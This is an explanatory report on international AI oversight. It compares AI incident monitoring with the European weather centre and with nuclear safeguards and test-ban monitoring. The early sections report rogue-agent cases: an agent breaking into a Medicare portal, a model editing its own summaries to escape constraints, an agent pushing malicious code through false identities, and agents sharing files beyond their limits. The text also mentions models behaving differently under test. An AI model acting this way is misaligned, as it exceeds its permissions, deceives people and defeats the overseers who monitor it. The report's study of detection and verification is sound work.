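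Australia could use this format to describe the Medicare break-in, and Canada could then compare it with a case of its own. But the framework does not require anyone to report incidents, does not change any country's law, and gives no guidance on preventing similar incidents. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want extra guidelines for getting information about causes and remedies from companies with privileged access. After an incident involving a rogue agent, other states most need to know the cause and the remedy. The OECD plans to let outsiders submit incidents in the common format, but was still developing the process when it described the monitor's method.

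### What news reports leave out

Journalists can report only what somebody discloses or discovers. The Medicare break-in became news after OpenAI had notified the Australian government, so press-based records could not have included it for almost three months. GovAI similarly notes that the other recent incidents became public through outside research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. Existing reporting duties, including the EU's, did not reliably reveal them.

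Even a disclosed case can be hard to count. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that changed the summaries it used to continue its own work so it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. A news monitor would probably record the announcement as one event, or omit it because nobody outside the company was harmed. OpenAI warned that its six cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, and described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

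Estimating an incident rate also requires the number of runs that went well, which reports rarely give. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives both figures for tests in July, in which Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% does not apply to ordinary products.

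### Looking for loss of control from outside

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders search for such cases themselves using open-source intelligence, the methods investigators use to track weapons or war crimes from public information. The paper draws on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and considers two dangers. An agent might escape its original environment and acquire resources, or an agent that an organisation legitimately installed might go beyond its task. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second more urgent because it requires no new abilities.

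They give priority to three kinds of evidence:

- Conversations that users publish may show deception or disobedience. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Public internet records may reveal that an agent has made unexpected connections or copied itself. Analysts could also watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models.
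- Differences between what an agent tells its operators and what it does may expose hidden activity.

A monitoring body would combine this evidence across countries. It would be independent of AI developers and of any single state, and would start with charitable funding. It would rely on AI safety institutes for data that is not public, though those institutes often depend on voluntary access themselves.

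Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has validated the methods against real incidents, and many of the most informative records, such as a model's internal logs, belong to companies. An agent that runs on local computers also leaves fewer traces outside them. The paper is too optimistic in claiming that all three approaches work without help from developers, because its summary table lists detecting unexpected connections or copying as hard without regulatory access.

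False alarms could be a larger obstacle. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 is out of control, and a detector flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag nine of the ten real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. Analysts would have to check more than 1,100 alerts for each real case they found. Published conversations pose another problem because users choose which ones to post and can edit or stage them.

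The paper appeared on 23 June 2026, four days after the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had not yet noticed. The clearest evidence of the break-in was probably in the portal's server logs and OpenAI's own records, neither of which was public. Open sources might be more useful in other cases. In one of OpenAI's six later disclosures, agents that should have used only local files shared them through a public file-hosting website, where an outsider could in principle have found them.

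### Who assesses, who forecasts and who detects

The table separates three tasks that official descriptions often don't clearly distinguish. For example, the UN calls its panel an "early-warning system", but the panel learned of the Hugging Face attack from public disclosures.

| Arrangement | Assessing evidence | Forecasting | Detecting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, for the most capable models | Partly, through scenarios and outside forecasts to 2030 | No |
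| UN scientific panel | Yes, for all non-military AI | Partly, mostly in general terms | No, but it analyses disclosed incidents |
| OECD monitor | No, it sorts unverified news | No | Only those that reach the press |
| OECD reporting framework | No | No | No, but it gives reports a common format |
| Open-source monitor (proposed) | No | No | Possibly, with many false alarms |

Governments thus get the most help with the task that needs the least from companies. Detection lags because the decisive records belong to developers, cloud providers and the organisations that agents break into. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The pilot could move reports between governments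 faster, but only after a company or a victim had noticed something and chosen to report it.

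## The European weather centre

European governments share the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a treaty organisation that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. National weather services use the results for their own forecasts and warnings. European weather forecasting has had a common budget and a track record for decades, whereas the network of AI safety institutes has no common budget and AI risk forecasts have almost no track record.

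### Why states with weather services founded another

A forecast for tomorrow depends mostly on the weather a few hundred kilometres away. But a disturbance over the Pacific can affect Europe within a week, so forecasting that far ahead requires simulating the entire atmosphere. In the early 1970s this took one of the fastest computers available and a large research team. If European countries had each done it separately, they would have paid several times for nearly the same calculation, because a global forecast made in Britain also covers Greece.

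The preamble to ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) still justifies the centre on the grounds that its work needs "resources on a scale exceeding those normally practicable at national level". It also mentions public safety, the European economy, the training of scientists and a boost to Europe's data-processing industry. Governments gave up very little in return, since their weather services kept their observing stations, short-range forecasts and contact with the public.

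The project grew out of COST, a European programme for scientific cooperation. According to *ECMWF History*, representatives of 14 countries considered the first draft of the convention in December 1971. Britain won the bid to host the centre because its site was close to the UK Met Office and the University of Reading. Brennek, in *ECMWF*, dates the convention's signing to 11 October 1973, and it came into force on 1 November 1975. According to the directory Copernical, the centre has issued operational forecasts since 1 August 1979, at first only five days a week. The service began more than seven and a half years after the 14 countries considered the draft.

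Amending the treaty was also slow. ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* shows that the Council, the members' governing body, unanimously adopted amendments in April 2005, partly to let in new members. Every member then had to accept them in writing, so they took effect only in June 2010, a delay longer than any AI safety institute has yet existed.

### What members pay

ECMWF's *Member States* lists 23 members, some of them non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Twelve cooperating states, including Israel and Morocco, also pay but have no seat on the Council.

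Each member country pays an assessed contribution in proportion to its national income. The Council updates these shares every three years, using each country's average gross national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. It can temporarily reduce the contribution of a country in special circumstances, such as a low income per head.

Member and cooperating states contributed £62.7 million in 2024, according to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*. That is slightly less than the reported yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The accounts do not break the total down by country, but the convention's provisional scale from the founding period gave Britain 16.66% and Luxembourg 0.12%. On those shares, Britain would have paid about £10.4 million and Luxembourg about £75,000. The actual payments differ because membership and relative incomes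 have changed and the total includes the cooperating states.

These contributions made up only a third of the centre's revenue of £189.2 million. Another £70.7 million came from two EU programmes: the Copernicus environmental services and Destination Earth, which builds detailed digital simulations of the planet. The centre spent more than half of that on outside contractors, so not all of the EU money adds to the forecasting budget. Still, the funding gives the EU considerable influence over an organisation it does not own.

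Members mostly pay on time. At the end of 2024 unpaid contributions came to about £650,000, or 1% of the year's total. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, reported CHF 44.3 million outstanding at the end of 2025, compared with CHF 51.8 million received. One likely reason for the difference is that the centre's members receive something they need every day. The centre can also charge interest on late payments, and a member loses its vote if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless the Council decides otherwise.

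### How members decide, and how they can leave

Each member has one vote, but money also counts in the most important decisions on spending.

| Decision | Majority required |
|---|---|
| Admitting or expelling a member; moving the headquarters | Unanimity, without the vote of a state facing expulsion |
| Budget; work programme; optional programmes; policy on distributing forecasts | Two-thirds of members, which must also pay two-thirds of contributions |
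| Scale of contributions; choice of director-general; long-term strategy | Two-thirds of members |
| Other matters | Simple majority |

The double majority protects both small and large contributors. If all 23 members vote, any eight can block a budget, however little they pay. Under the founding scale of contributions, no country could block a budget alone, but Germany could have done so with either France or Britain. Abstentions do not count, so a member with doubts can let a decision pass without supporting it.

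ECMWF can keep forecasting if its budget is blocked. Its *Financial Regulations* (2026) allow the director-general to spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, and members must pay their share by the 15th. The director-general and staff must not take instructions from any government, and no country can reserve a post for its own nationals.

Optional programmes allow some members to go further than others. A member or group proposes one, and every member takes part unless it formally opts out. The Council must approve each programme by the double majority, so a few members cannot commit the centre to a project that most oppose. Spending on optional programmes was about £412,000 in 2024. The system has had little effect on the budget and is useful mainly for resolving disagreements.

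A member that gave notice of withdrawal in 2026 would remain a member until the end of 2028. It would still have to help pay for commitments made by then, and it would lose its rights to the centre's assets. Under the convention, if departures raise the other members' contributions by one-fifth, the centre dissolves unless the remaining members vote by the double majority to keep it.

If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves and the budget stays the same, the other members' bills rise by *s*/(1 − *s*). This increase reaches the rule's threshold of one-fifth when *s* is one-sixth, or 16.67%. On the founding scale, Germany's departure would have raised the other bills by 27% and France's by 25%, so either would have triggered the rule. Britain's would have raised them by 19.99%, just below the threshold. The rule protects small countries from having to finance an organisation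 that has lost its main funders, but it also lets those funders threaten to trigger it by leaving, which a small member cannot do.

### Who may use the forecasts

The centre owns its forecasts and software. Members receive a free licence to use them for weather forecasting, and the Council sets the terms for members' other uses. For many years the centre also sold forecasts and data to outsiders, which brought in £12.6 million in 2024, about 7% of its revenue.

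In October 2025 the centre opened its entire catalogue of real-time data to everyone under a licence that allows commercial use. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), this was meant to support research, innovation and early warnings in poorer countries. Open access also makes it easier for a country to benefit without joining, which could tempt a government that needs to save money.

Members still have other advantages. They control the research programme, send staff on training courses and can use 25% of the centre's computing power. A country that left would probably still get good forecasts, but could no longer influence which regions or kinds of weather the scientists try to forecast better. The centre can afford to offer open data because its members pay for the work in advance and each extra user costs very little.

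### From observations to a warning

The data come from satellites, aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations in almost every country. Under the WMO's 2021 data policy, members must exchange "core" data, the observations needed for basic forecasting and warnings, free of charge and without restrictions. The policy encourages them to share a wider group of data but does not require it. Many more countries take part in this exchange than belong to the centre, because a European forecast needs observations from Africa, Asia and the open ocean.

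A UN fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, helps countries that cannot afford enough observing stations. The centre already processes additional observations from Africa and the Caribbean islands. Rich countries also benefit from these payments, because better measurements over Africa improve the global forecast.

The centre collects about 800 million observations a day and feeds 60 million of them into its physics-based forecasting system. The system starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which estimates the present state of the atmosphere and oceans. It adjusts this estimate to fit the new observations, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. This step, called data assimilation, also estimates conditions in places without instruments. The system then applies the equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture in small time steps until the end of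 the forecast period.

Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow quickly, so since November 1992 the centre has also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters can be fairly confident of a storm if all the forecasts show it in the same place, and can give it a low probability if it appears in only a few.

According to ECMWF, its member and cooperating states receive its predictions in real time and use them to prepare forecasts for their own users. National services combine the global predictions with more detailed local models, radar and knowledge of the terrain. National authorities decide whether to issue a warning, because it may close schools or start an evacuation. Governments find it easier to share the work of computing predictions because each keeps control over its own warnings.

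### How the centre keeps score

Forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that follows. One standard measure is the anomaly correlation, which shows how well a forecast predicted departures from the normal weather for that place and date:

ACC = Σ(*f* − *c*)(*o* − *c*) / √[Σ(*f* − *c*)² × Σ(*o* − *c*)²]

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* is what happened and *c* is the normal value, and the sums run over many places. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no relation to the actual departures from normal scores about 0. Suppose a forecast for three cities predicts temperatures 4° above, 2° below and 1° above normal. The actual temperatures are 3° above, 1° below and 1° below. The top of the fraction is 12 + 2 − 1 = 13, and the bottom is √(21 × 11), or about 15.2, so the score is 0.86. The formula subtracts *c* so that a forecaster can't look skilful just by predicting that July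 will be warm.

Meteorologists usually apply the measure to air pressure patterns about 5.5 kilometres above the ground, which show where large weather systems are. They can then record how many days ahead a forecast stays above a fixed score, such as 0.8. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet put the long-term gain in skill at about one day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast had become as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Most of this progress came from many small improvements in observations, computers and methods, but some upgrades bring larger gains. A recent upgrade to the centre's physics-based system improved its upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

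Scientists need many occasions to check a probability. If ten of 50 ensemble forecasts show heavy rain, the chance of it should be about 20%, so heavy rain should fall on about 20 of 100 similar occasions. If it falls on 40, the ensemble understates the risk, and the scientists know what to correct.

The centre evaluates its own work, but a committee of national experts reviews the results every year. National services can compare the forecasts with their own measurements, and since October 2025 outsiders have been able to do the same with the full real-time data, so any exaggeration in the centre's evaluation would soon be noticed.

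### Bologna, Bonn and machine learning

Three changes in the past decade tested how well a treaty organisation can adapt. The first was moving the centre's computers to Italy. The centre signed a hosting agreement in June 2017 and ordered a new supercomputer from the French company Atos in December 2019. It planned to start the lease and service contract in September 2021, after tests, but they began 19 months late, in April 2023. At the end of 2023 Atos still owed the centre £3 million in damages. Even an established institution with money and a clear need took almost six years to get from the hosting agreement to the start of the contract.

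The Bonn office opened much faster. In 2020 the centre decided to move its Copernicus work from Reading to EU territory. doc.surf's *European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts* attributes the decision to Brexit. Members chose Bonn that December after a competition, and the first staff moved into temporary offices seven months later. By 2025 Bonn had 222 of the centre's 578 employees, compared with 305 in Reading and 51 in Bologna. Britain remained a member and kept the headquarters because the centre is not an EU body, but it lost many of the jobs that depended on EU money.

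A machine-learning model forecasts by learning from past weather how the atmosphere usually develops, instead of solving equations of motion as the centre's older system does. In 2023 the Council allocated £8.365 million from an earlier surplus to a four-year project, and the centre began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside the older system. A version that makes a single forecast became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed in July.

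Both versions outperformed their physics-based counterparts on most measures at almost all forecast lengths. Medium-range errors were typically 5–15% lower, and the ensemble's gains reached 20% on some measures, including surface temperature. The centre also says the single forecast can use up to 1,000 times less energy. The AIFS still needs the physics-based system to turn observations into a starting point. The new ensemble is also less detailed, with a grid spacing of 31 kilometres instead of 9.

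The centre could adopt machine learning quickly because it already had staff, spare money and an archive going back decades. The convention specifies only "numerical methods" for forecasting, so governments did not have to amend it. Most importantly, the scientists could run the old and new systems on the same days and compare their errors. Smaller countries are also taking part in the research. According to Meteorological Technology International, Latvia and Morocco joined the members' shared machine-learning project in January 2026, and Slovenia will follow in 2027.

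### How far the comparison with AI holds

The financial case for the centre also applies well to AI testing. The centre spent £23.6 million on computing in 2024, which few small countries would want to pay alone for the same forecasts. AI institutes could likewise split the cost of tests they would otherwise duplicate. Governments also all need to know what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two, just as they need to know where a storm is heading.

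Money would not solve the problem of access, though. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and a country that shares its pressure readings usually gains more from its neighbours' readings than it gives away. An AI developer that shares its models may expose trade secrets, and its home state can block access, as Britain found. Even with the best computers in Europe, a joint AI centre could be limited to testing models that anyone can download.

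The atmosphere follows the same physical laws today as it did in 1979, so weather data from that year is still useful for training the AIFS. But test results for one AI model may reveal little about its successor a few months later. Measuring the weather also does not change it, while some AI models may behave differently during a test.

Verification is the hardest feature to copy. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast every day can check 365 forecasts a year against the actual weather. A forecast made in 2026 about AI in 2030 can be checked only once, after four years, by which time the forecasters may have changed their methods several times. Serious incidents are also rare and often secret, so a year without a reported disaster is poor evidence that a low risk estimate was right.

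AI forecasters could come closer to the weather centre's practice by making narrower, shorter-term predictions. For example, they could publish probabilities for the length of programming task the best agents will be able to complete six months later, then score the forecasts when the date arrives. After several dozen such forecasts, governments would begin to know whose probabilities to trust. But the scores would measure skill at predicting capabilities, and a forecaster who is good at that may still be poor at predicting harm.

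## Nuclear inspections and test-ban monitoring

Unlike national weather services, which have little reason to falsify their readings, a government secretly building a nuclear weapon has a strong reason to falsify its uranium accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty organisation founded in Vienna in 1957, checks whether such accounts are true. Its safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Proposals for controlling AI often use them as a model. A second organisation in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions, under a treaty that has never come into force.

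### From declaration to referral

The IAEA normally needs a country's agreement to inspect it. Most states agreed because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty allowed the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States) to keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any, and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five voluntarily let inspectors into some of their civil plants.

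Safeguards begin when a government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and how each plant works. The government then reports changes.

The next step is accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, so it should have 105 kg left. If the operator measures only 103.5 kg, the other 1.5 kg is "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a test that treats a gap as significant only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. If one standard deviation is 1 kg, a 1.5 kg gap is not significant, although somebody could have taken the plutonium. A stricter limit would catch smaller thefts but raise more false alarms. At two standard deviations, about one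 account in 20 would fail even if nothing had been taken.

Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the material itself. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. Between visits, cameras record movements and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua says the verifications took place in 191 states, but this is probably the number of states with safeguards agreements in force, which the IAEA put at 191 in June 2025. Many of those states have almost no nuclear material to inspect.

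Each year the agency's staff draw a conclusion about every state they can assess. If they cannot resolve a problem, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance, so the finding is partly political. If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to refer the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto them.

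### How many containers to check

A state can also remove material and leave the books unchanged. The accounts then balance, and inspectors can discover the removal only by measuring a container the material came from. They rarely have time to measure every container, so they choose a random sample.

Suppose a store holds *N* containers, and a state would have to empty *d* of them to get enough material for a bomb. If inspectors check *n* containers, each empty one escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If β is the accepted chance of missing them all, setting this expression equal to β and solving for *n* gives:

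*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

The glossary gives the same formula and rounds the result up. In it, *d* is the amount of material that inspectors want to detect divided by the average content of a container, also rounded up. For plutonium, the IAEA's standard amount is 8 kg, so if the store has 200 containers with 1 kg each, *d* is 8. With a 10% chance of missing all eight, the calculation is 200 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/8</sup>) = 50.02. Inspectors need to check about 50 containers, or 51 under the agency's rounding rule.

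The formula is an approximation because it treats the empty containers as if the checks missed each one independently. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr of the IAEA, compares the formula with the exact method. In this example, the exact chance of missing all eight is 9.5% with 50 checks and 10.1% with 49. Inspectors who use the simpler formula therefore make one unnecessary check.

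The size of the containers matters much more. If each held 8 kg, a state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200. If each held 100 g, it would need to empty 80, and six checks would be enough. The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals a theft. A state could instead take a little from many containers, which inspectors can detect only with more precise measurements. Most importantly, *N* covers only the containers that the state has declared, so inspectors would never sample material in a secret building.

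### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq exploited this weakness in the 1980s. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium (raise its share of the isotope needed for a bomb). Iraq had done some of this work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. In July 1991 the Board found Iraq in non-compliance.

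Governments had designed the old inspections to verify declarations, and the inspections had roughly done that. Governments now wanted the IAEA to look for undeclared activities as well. In the early 1990s its Board confirmed that existing agreements allowed some of this, including special inspections at undeclared locations. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can accept or refuse.

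A state with an Additional Protocol must also declare activities that may not involve nuclear material, such as research on enrichment and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They may wipe surfaces with clean cloths and send them to laboratories, which can identify single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Even a carefully cleaned building may retain such particles. Sampling the air, water or soil of a whole region still requires the Board's approval.

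These rights let the IAEA conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". Without them, it can usually confirm this only for declared material. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2024, although 137 had an Additional Protocol in force alongside a comprehensive agreement. Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية* gives the same figure for 2025. For another 63 states, the agency was still checking for undeclared activities. Nearly 30 years after the reform, it could give its strongest assurance for only about two-fifths of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

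### Euratom and the Brazilian-Argentine agency

In two regions, neighbouring states also inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint body. A European treaty created the older body, Euratom, in 1957. The European Commission runs Euratom's inspections in all EU member states, including at French civil plants. Operators send their nuclear material accounts to the Commission, which passes the required reports to the IAEA. The Commission can also punish an operator, in serious cases by taking away its nuclear material, while the IAEA can act only through governments.

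Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA and Euratom both inspect plants in EU states without nuclear weapons. At first they duplicated much of the work. In 1992 they agreed to plan inspections together, share equipment and laboratory work, and send only one inspector when one was enough. Sharing is limited because the IAEA must be able to reach its own conclusions, and its rules for shared cameras and seals include measures to protect that independence. If Euratom made a mistake or covered for a member state, the IAEA might still notice.

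Brazil and Argentina started from much greater mistrust. Both had military governments and enrichment programmes outside full international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After relations gradually improved, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, so they have a strong motive to find violations.

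In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement. The two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions, as it does with Euratom. ABACC predates both countries' membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. It is not a full substitute for newer tools such as the Additional Protocol, which neither country had brought into force by 2025.

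In a 2004 dispute over trade secrets, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, arguing that inspectors might reveal their design. The IAEA eventually accepted an incomplete view of the machines and relied on other checks, including measures to track the material entering and leaving. This suggests that inspectors who can track a plant's material may not need to see every detail of its equipment.

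### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them, including China, India, North Korea and the United States, have not done so, and a ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In 1996, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission for the future Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The full design has 337 facilities. The system is still officially provisional, but most of its stations have sent data for many years.

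| Type | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---:|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low sounds in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half of the stations, radioactive gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

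Host countries generally own and operate the stations, which send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there combine signals from several stations to calculate when and where an event occurred, and analysts then correct the results. All signatories can receive the raw data as well as the finished bulletins, so a government with few experts can use the centre's analysis, and one that distrusts it can do its own.

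Signatories pay assessed contributions based on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. The total is around $130 million a year. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it pays roughly a fifth of the total and gains data from places where it could not easily install its own instruments. Other countries also have everyday reasons to contribute, since tsunami warning centres use the seismic and hydroacoustic data.

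The system detected North Korea's third nuclear test on 12 February 2013, when 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations registered an event of about magnitude 5 at the country's known test site. Signatories had the first automatic results in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake mostly makes rocks slide past each other, so the two produce different patterns of waves. Seismic data could therefore show that this was probably an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, because a very large chemical explosion produces similar waves.

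That evidence took 55 days to arrive, when a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of the gas xenon in early April. Their proportions fitted a nuclear fission event more than 50 days before. Scientists used weather data to trace the air back and found that the gas could have come from the test site. By then the Security Council had tightened sanctions on North Korea.

The CTBTO reported the measurements and how consistent they were with an explosion, but did not rule on whether North Korea had broken an international obligation. Under the treaty, only states make the final judgement about an event. North Korea had not signed the treaty, and the Security Council acted under its own earlier resolutions.

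Leaving the judgement to states makes the system easier for rivals to share. Russia and the United States can both host stations and help pay for the data centre without accepting its staff as judges over them. But a government can also deny what happened despite strong evidence. Members cannot request an on-site inspection unless the treaty enters into force. An inspection could then cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council.

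### Where inspectors have access in 2026

Iran is now the most serious test of IAEA safeguards. In June 2025 the Board found it in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared sites, where inspectors had found traces of uranium. Western officials suspect that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran says its nuclear work is entirely peaceful.

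Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's latest report, describes what followed. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. The following February, in a letter quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A second war began at the end of February.

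The Board took 454 days to refer Iran after the finding of June 2025. Britain, France, Germany and the United States acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the statute had obliged the Board to make the referral. The Board put it off at one meeting after another to give Iran time to change course. It voted for the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Murphy (2026) reported that it was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer considers sanctions unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, have vetoes in the Security Council.

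On the same day, Iran's ambassador argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) that Iran could not give safe access to bombed sites under threat of further attack, and that the IAEA had been the first to stop inspections. He also pointed out that the agency had never reported a diversion of material. The attacks explain part of the loss of access, but they cannot explain the failures that led to the original finding, which came before the first strike. Najafi's claim that Iran had not suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

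By mid-November, IAEA inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could no longer confirm that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, though this is not evidence that it had. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. This stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity" in highly enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran has verified the location of this uranium since June 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that Iran would keep inspectors away from damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and its other conditions had been met.

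A change of government can restore inspectors' access to a country. The IAEA settled its questions about Syria's past nuclear work with the help of the country's new government, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی*. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, still does not admit inspectors, and Sada El-Balad notes that the agency cannot draw any conclusion about the country.

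Safeguards in Iran did not prevent inspectors from losing access, but other governments knew from earlier inspections how much nuclear material was involved, and they knew when the checks stopped. No international body has a comparable inventory of advanced AI models or of the computers used to train them.

### The case for an IAEA for AI

Politicians have also called for a new AI agency, but researchers have made the more detailed proposals. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would spread AI's benefits and check that countries supervise their developers. The agency would grow out of the network of national institutes. A separate agreement would stop states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules.

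The main objection is that a frontier model's weights, unlike plutonium, are a file that can be copied. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nuclear accounting works because the same kilogram of material cannot be in two places at once, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the stock afterwards will find nothing missing. Running the model does not use it up either.

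| | Nuclear material | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes, exactly and cheaply | No |
| Does theft leave a gap in the stock? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What can a count show? | Whether enough for a bomb is missing | Very little | How much computing a site could do |

Belfield proposes counting the chips and supervising the sites where companies train models. Training a frontier model takes months and ties up a large part of a company's computing power. It also depends on a few suppliers. Belfield writes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas nuclear-related goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. If training kept growing at the same rate until 2030, a single run could use tens of millions of today's chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people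 uses, and a government would struggle to hide a site of that size.

The IAEA's sampling formula suggests that counting chips could be practical. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips at one site, and a secret training run elsewhere would need 10,000 of them. Inspectors would have to check only 24 of the listed chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If better methods cut the number needed for the same run to 100, inspectors would have to check 2,277. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or companies could spread training over many small sites.

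Even a full count of the chips would not show what they were doing. He suggests that data centres send auditors anonymised reports on their use. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late response might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. These checks would reveal little about the developer's work, much as the panels at Resende protected Brazil's centrifuges, but they would not reveal much about whether the resulting model was dangerous either. That requires testing the model itself, and Chatham House warns that testers may need to copy it, which could help it spread before anyone has tested it properly. An agency could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's own computers, but it would then have to trust equipment that the developer controls.

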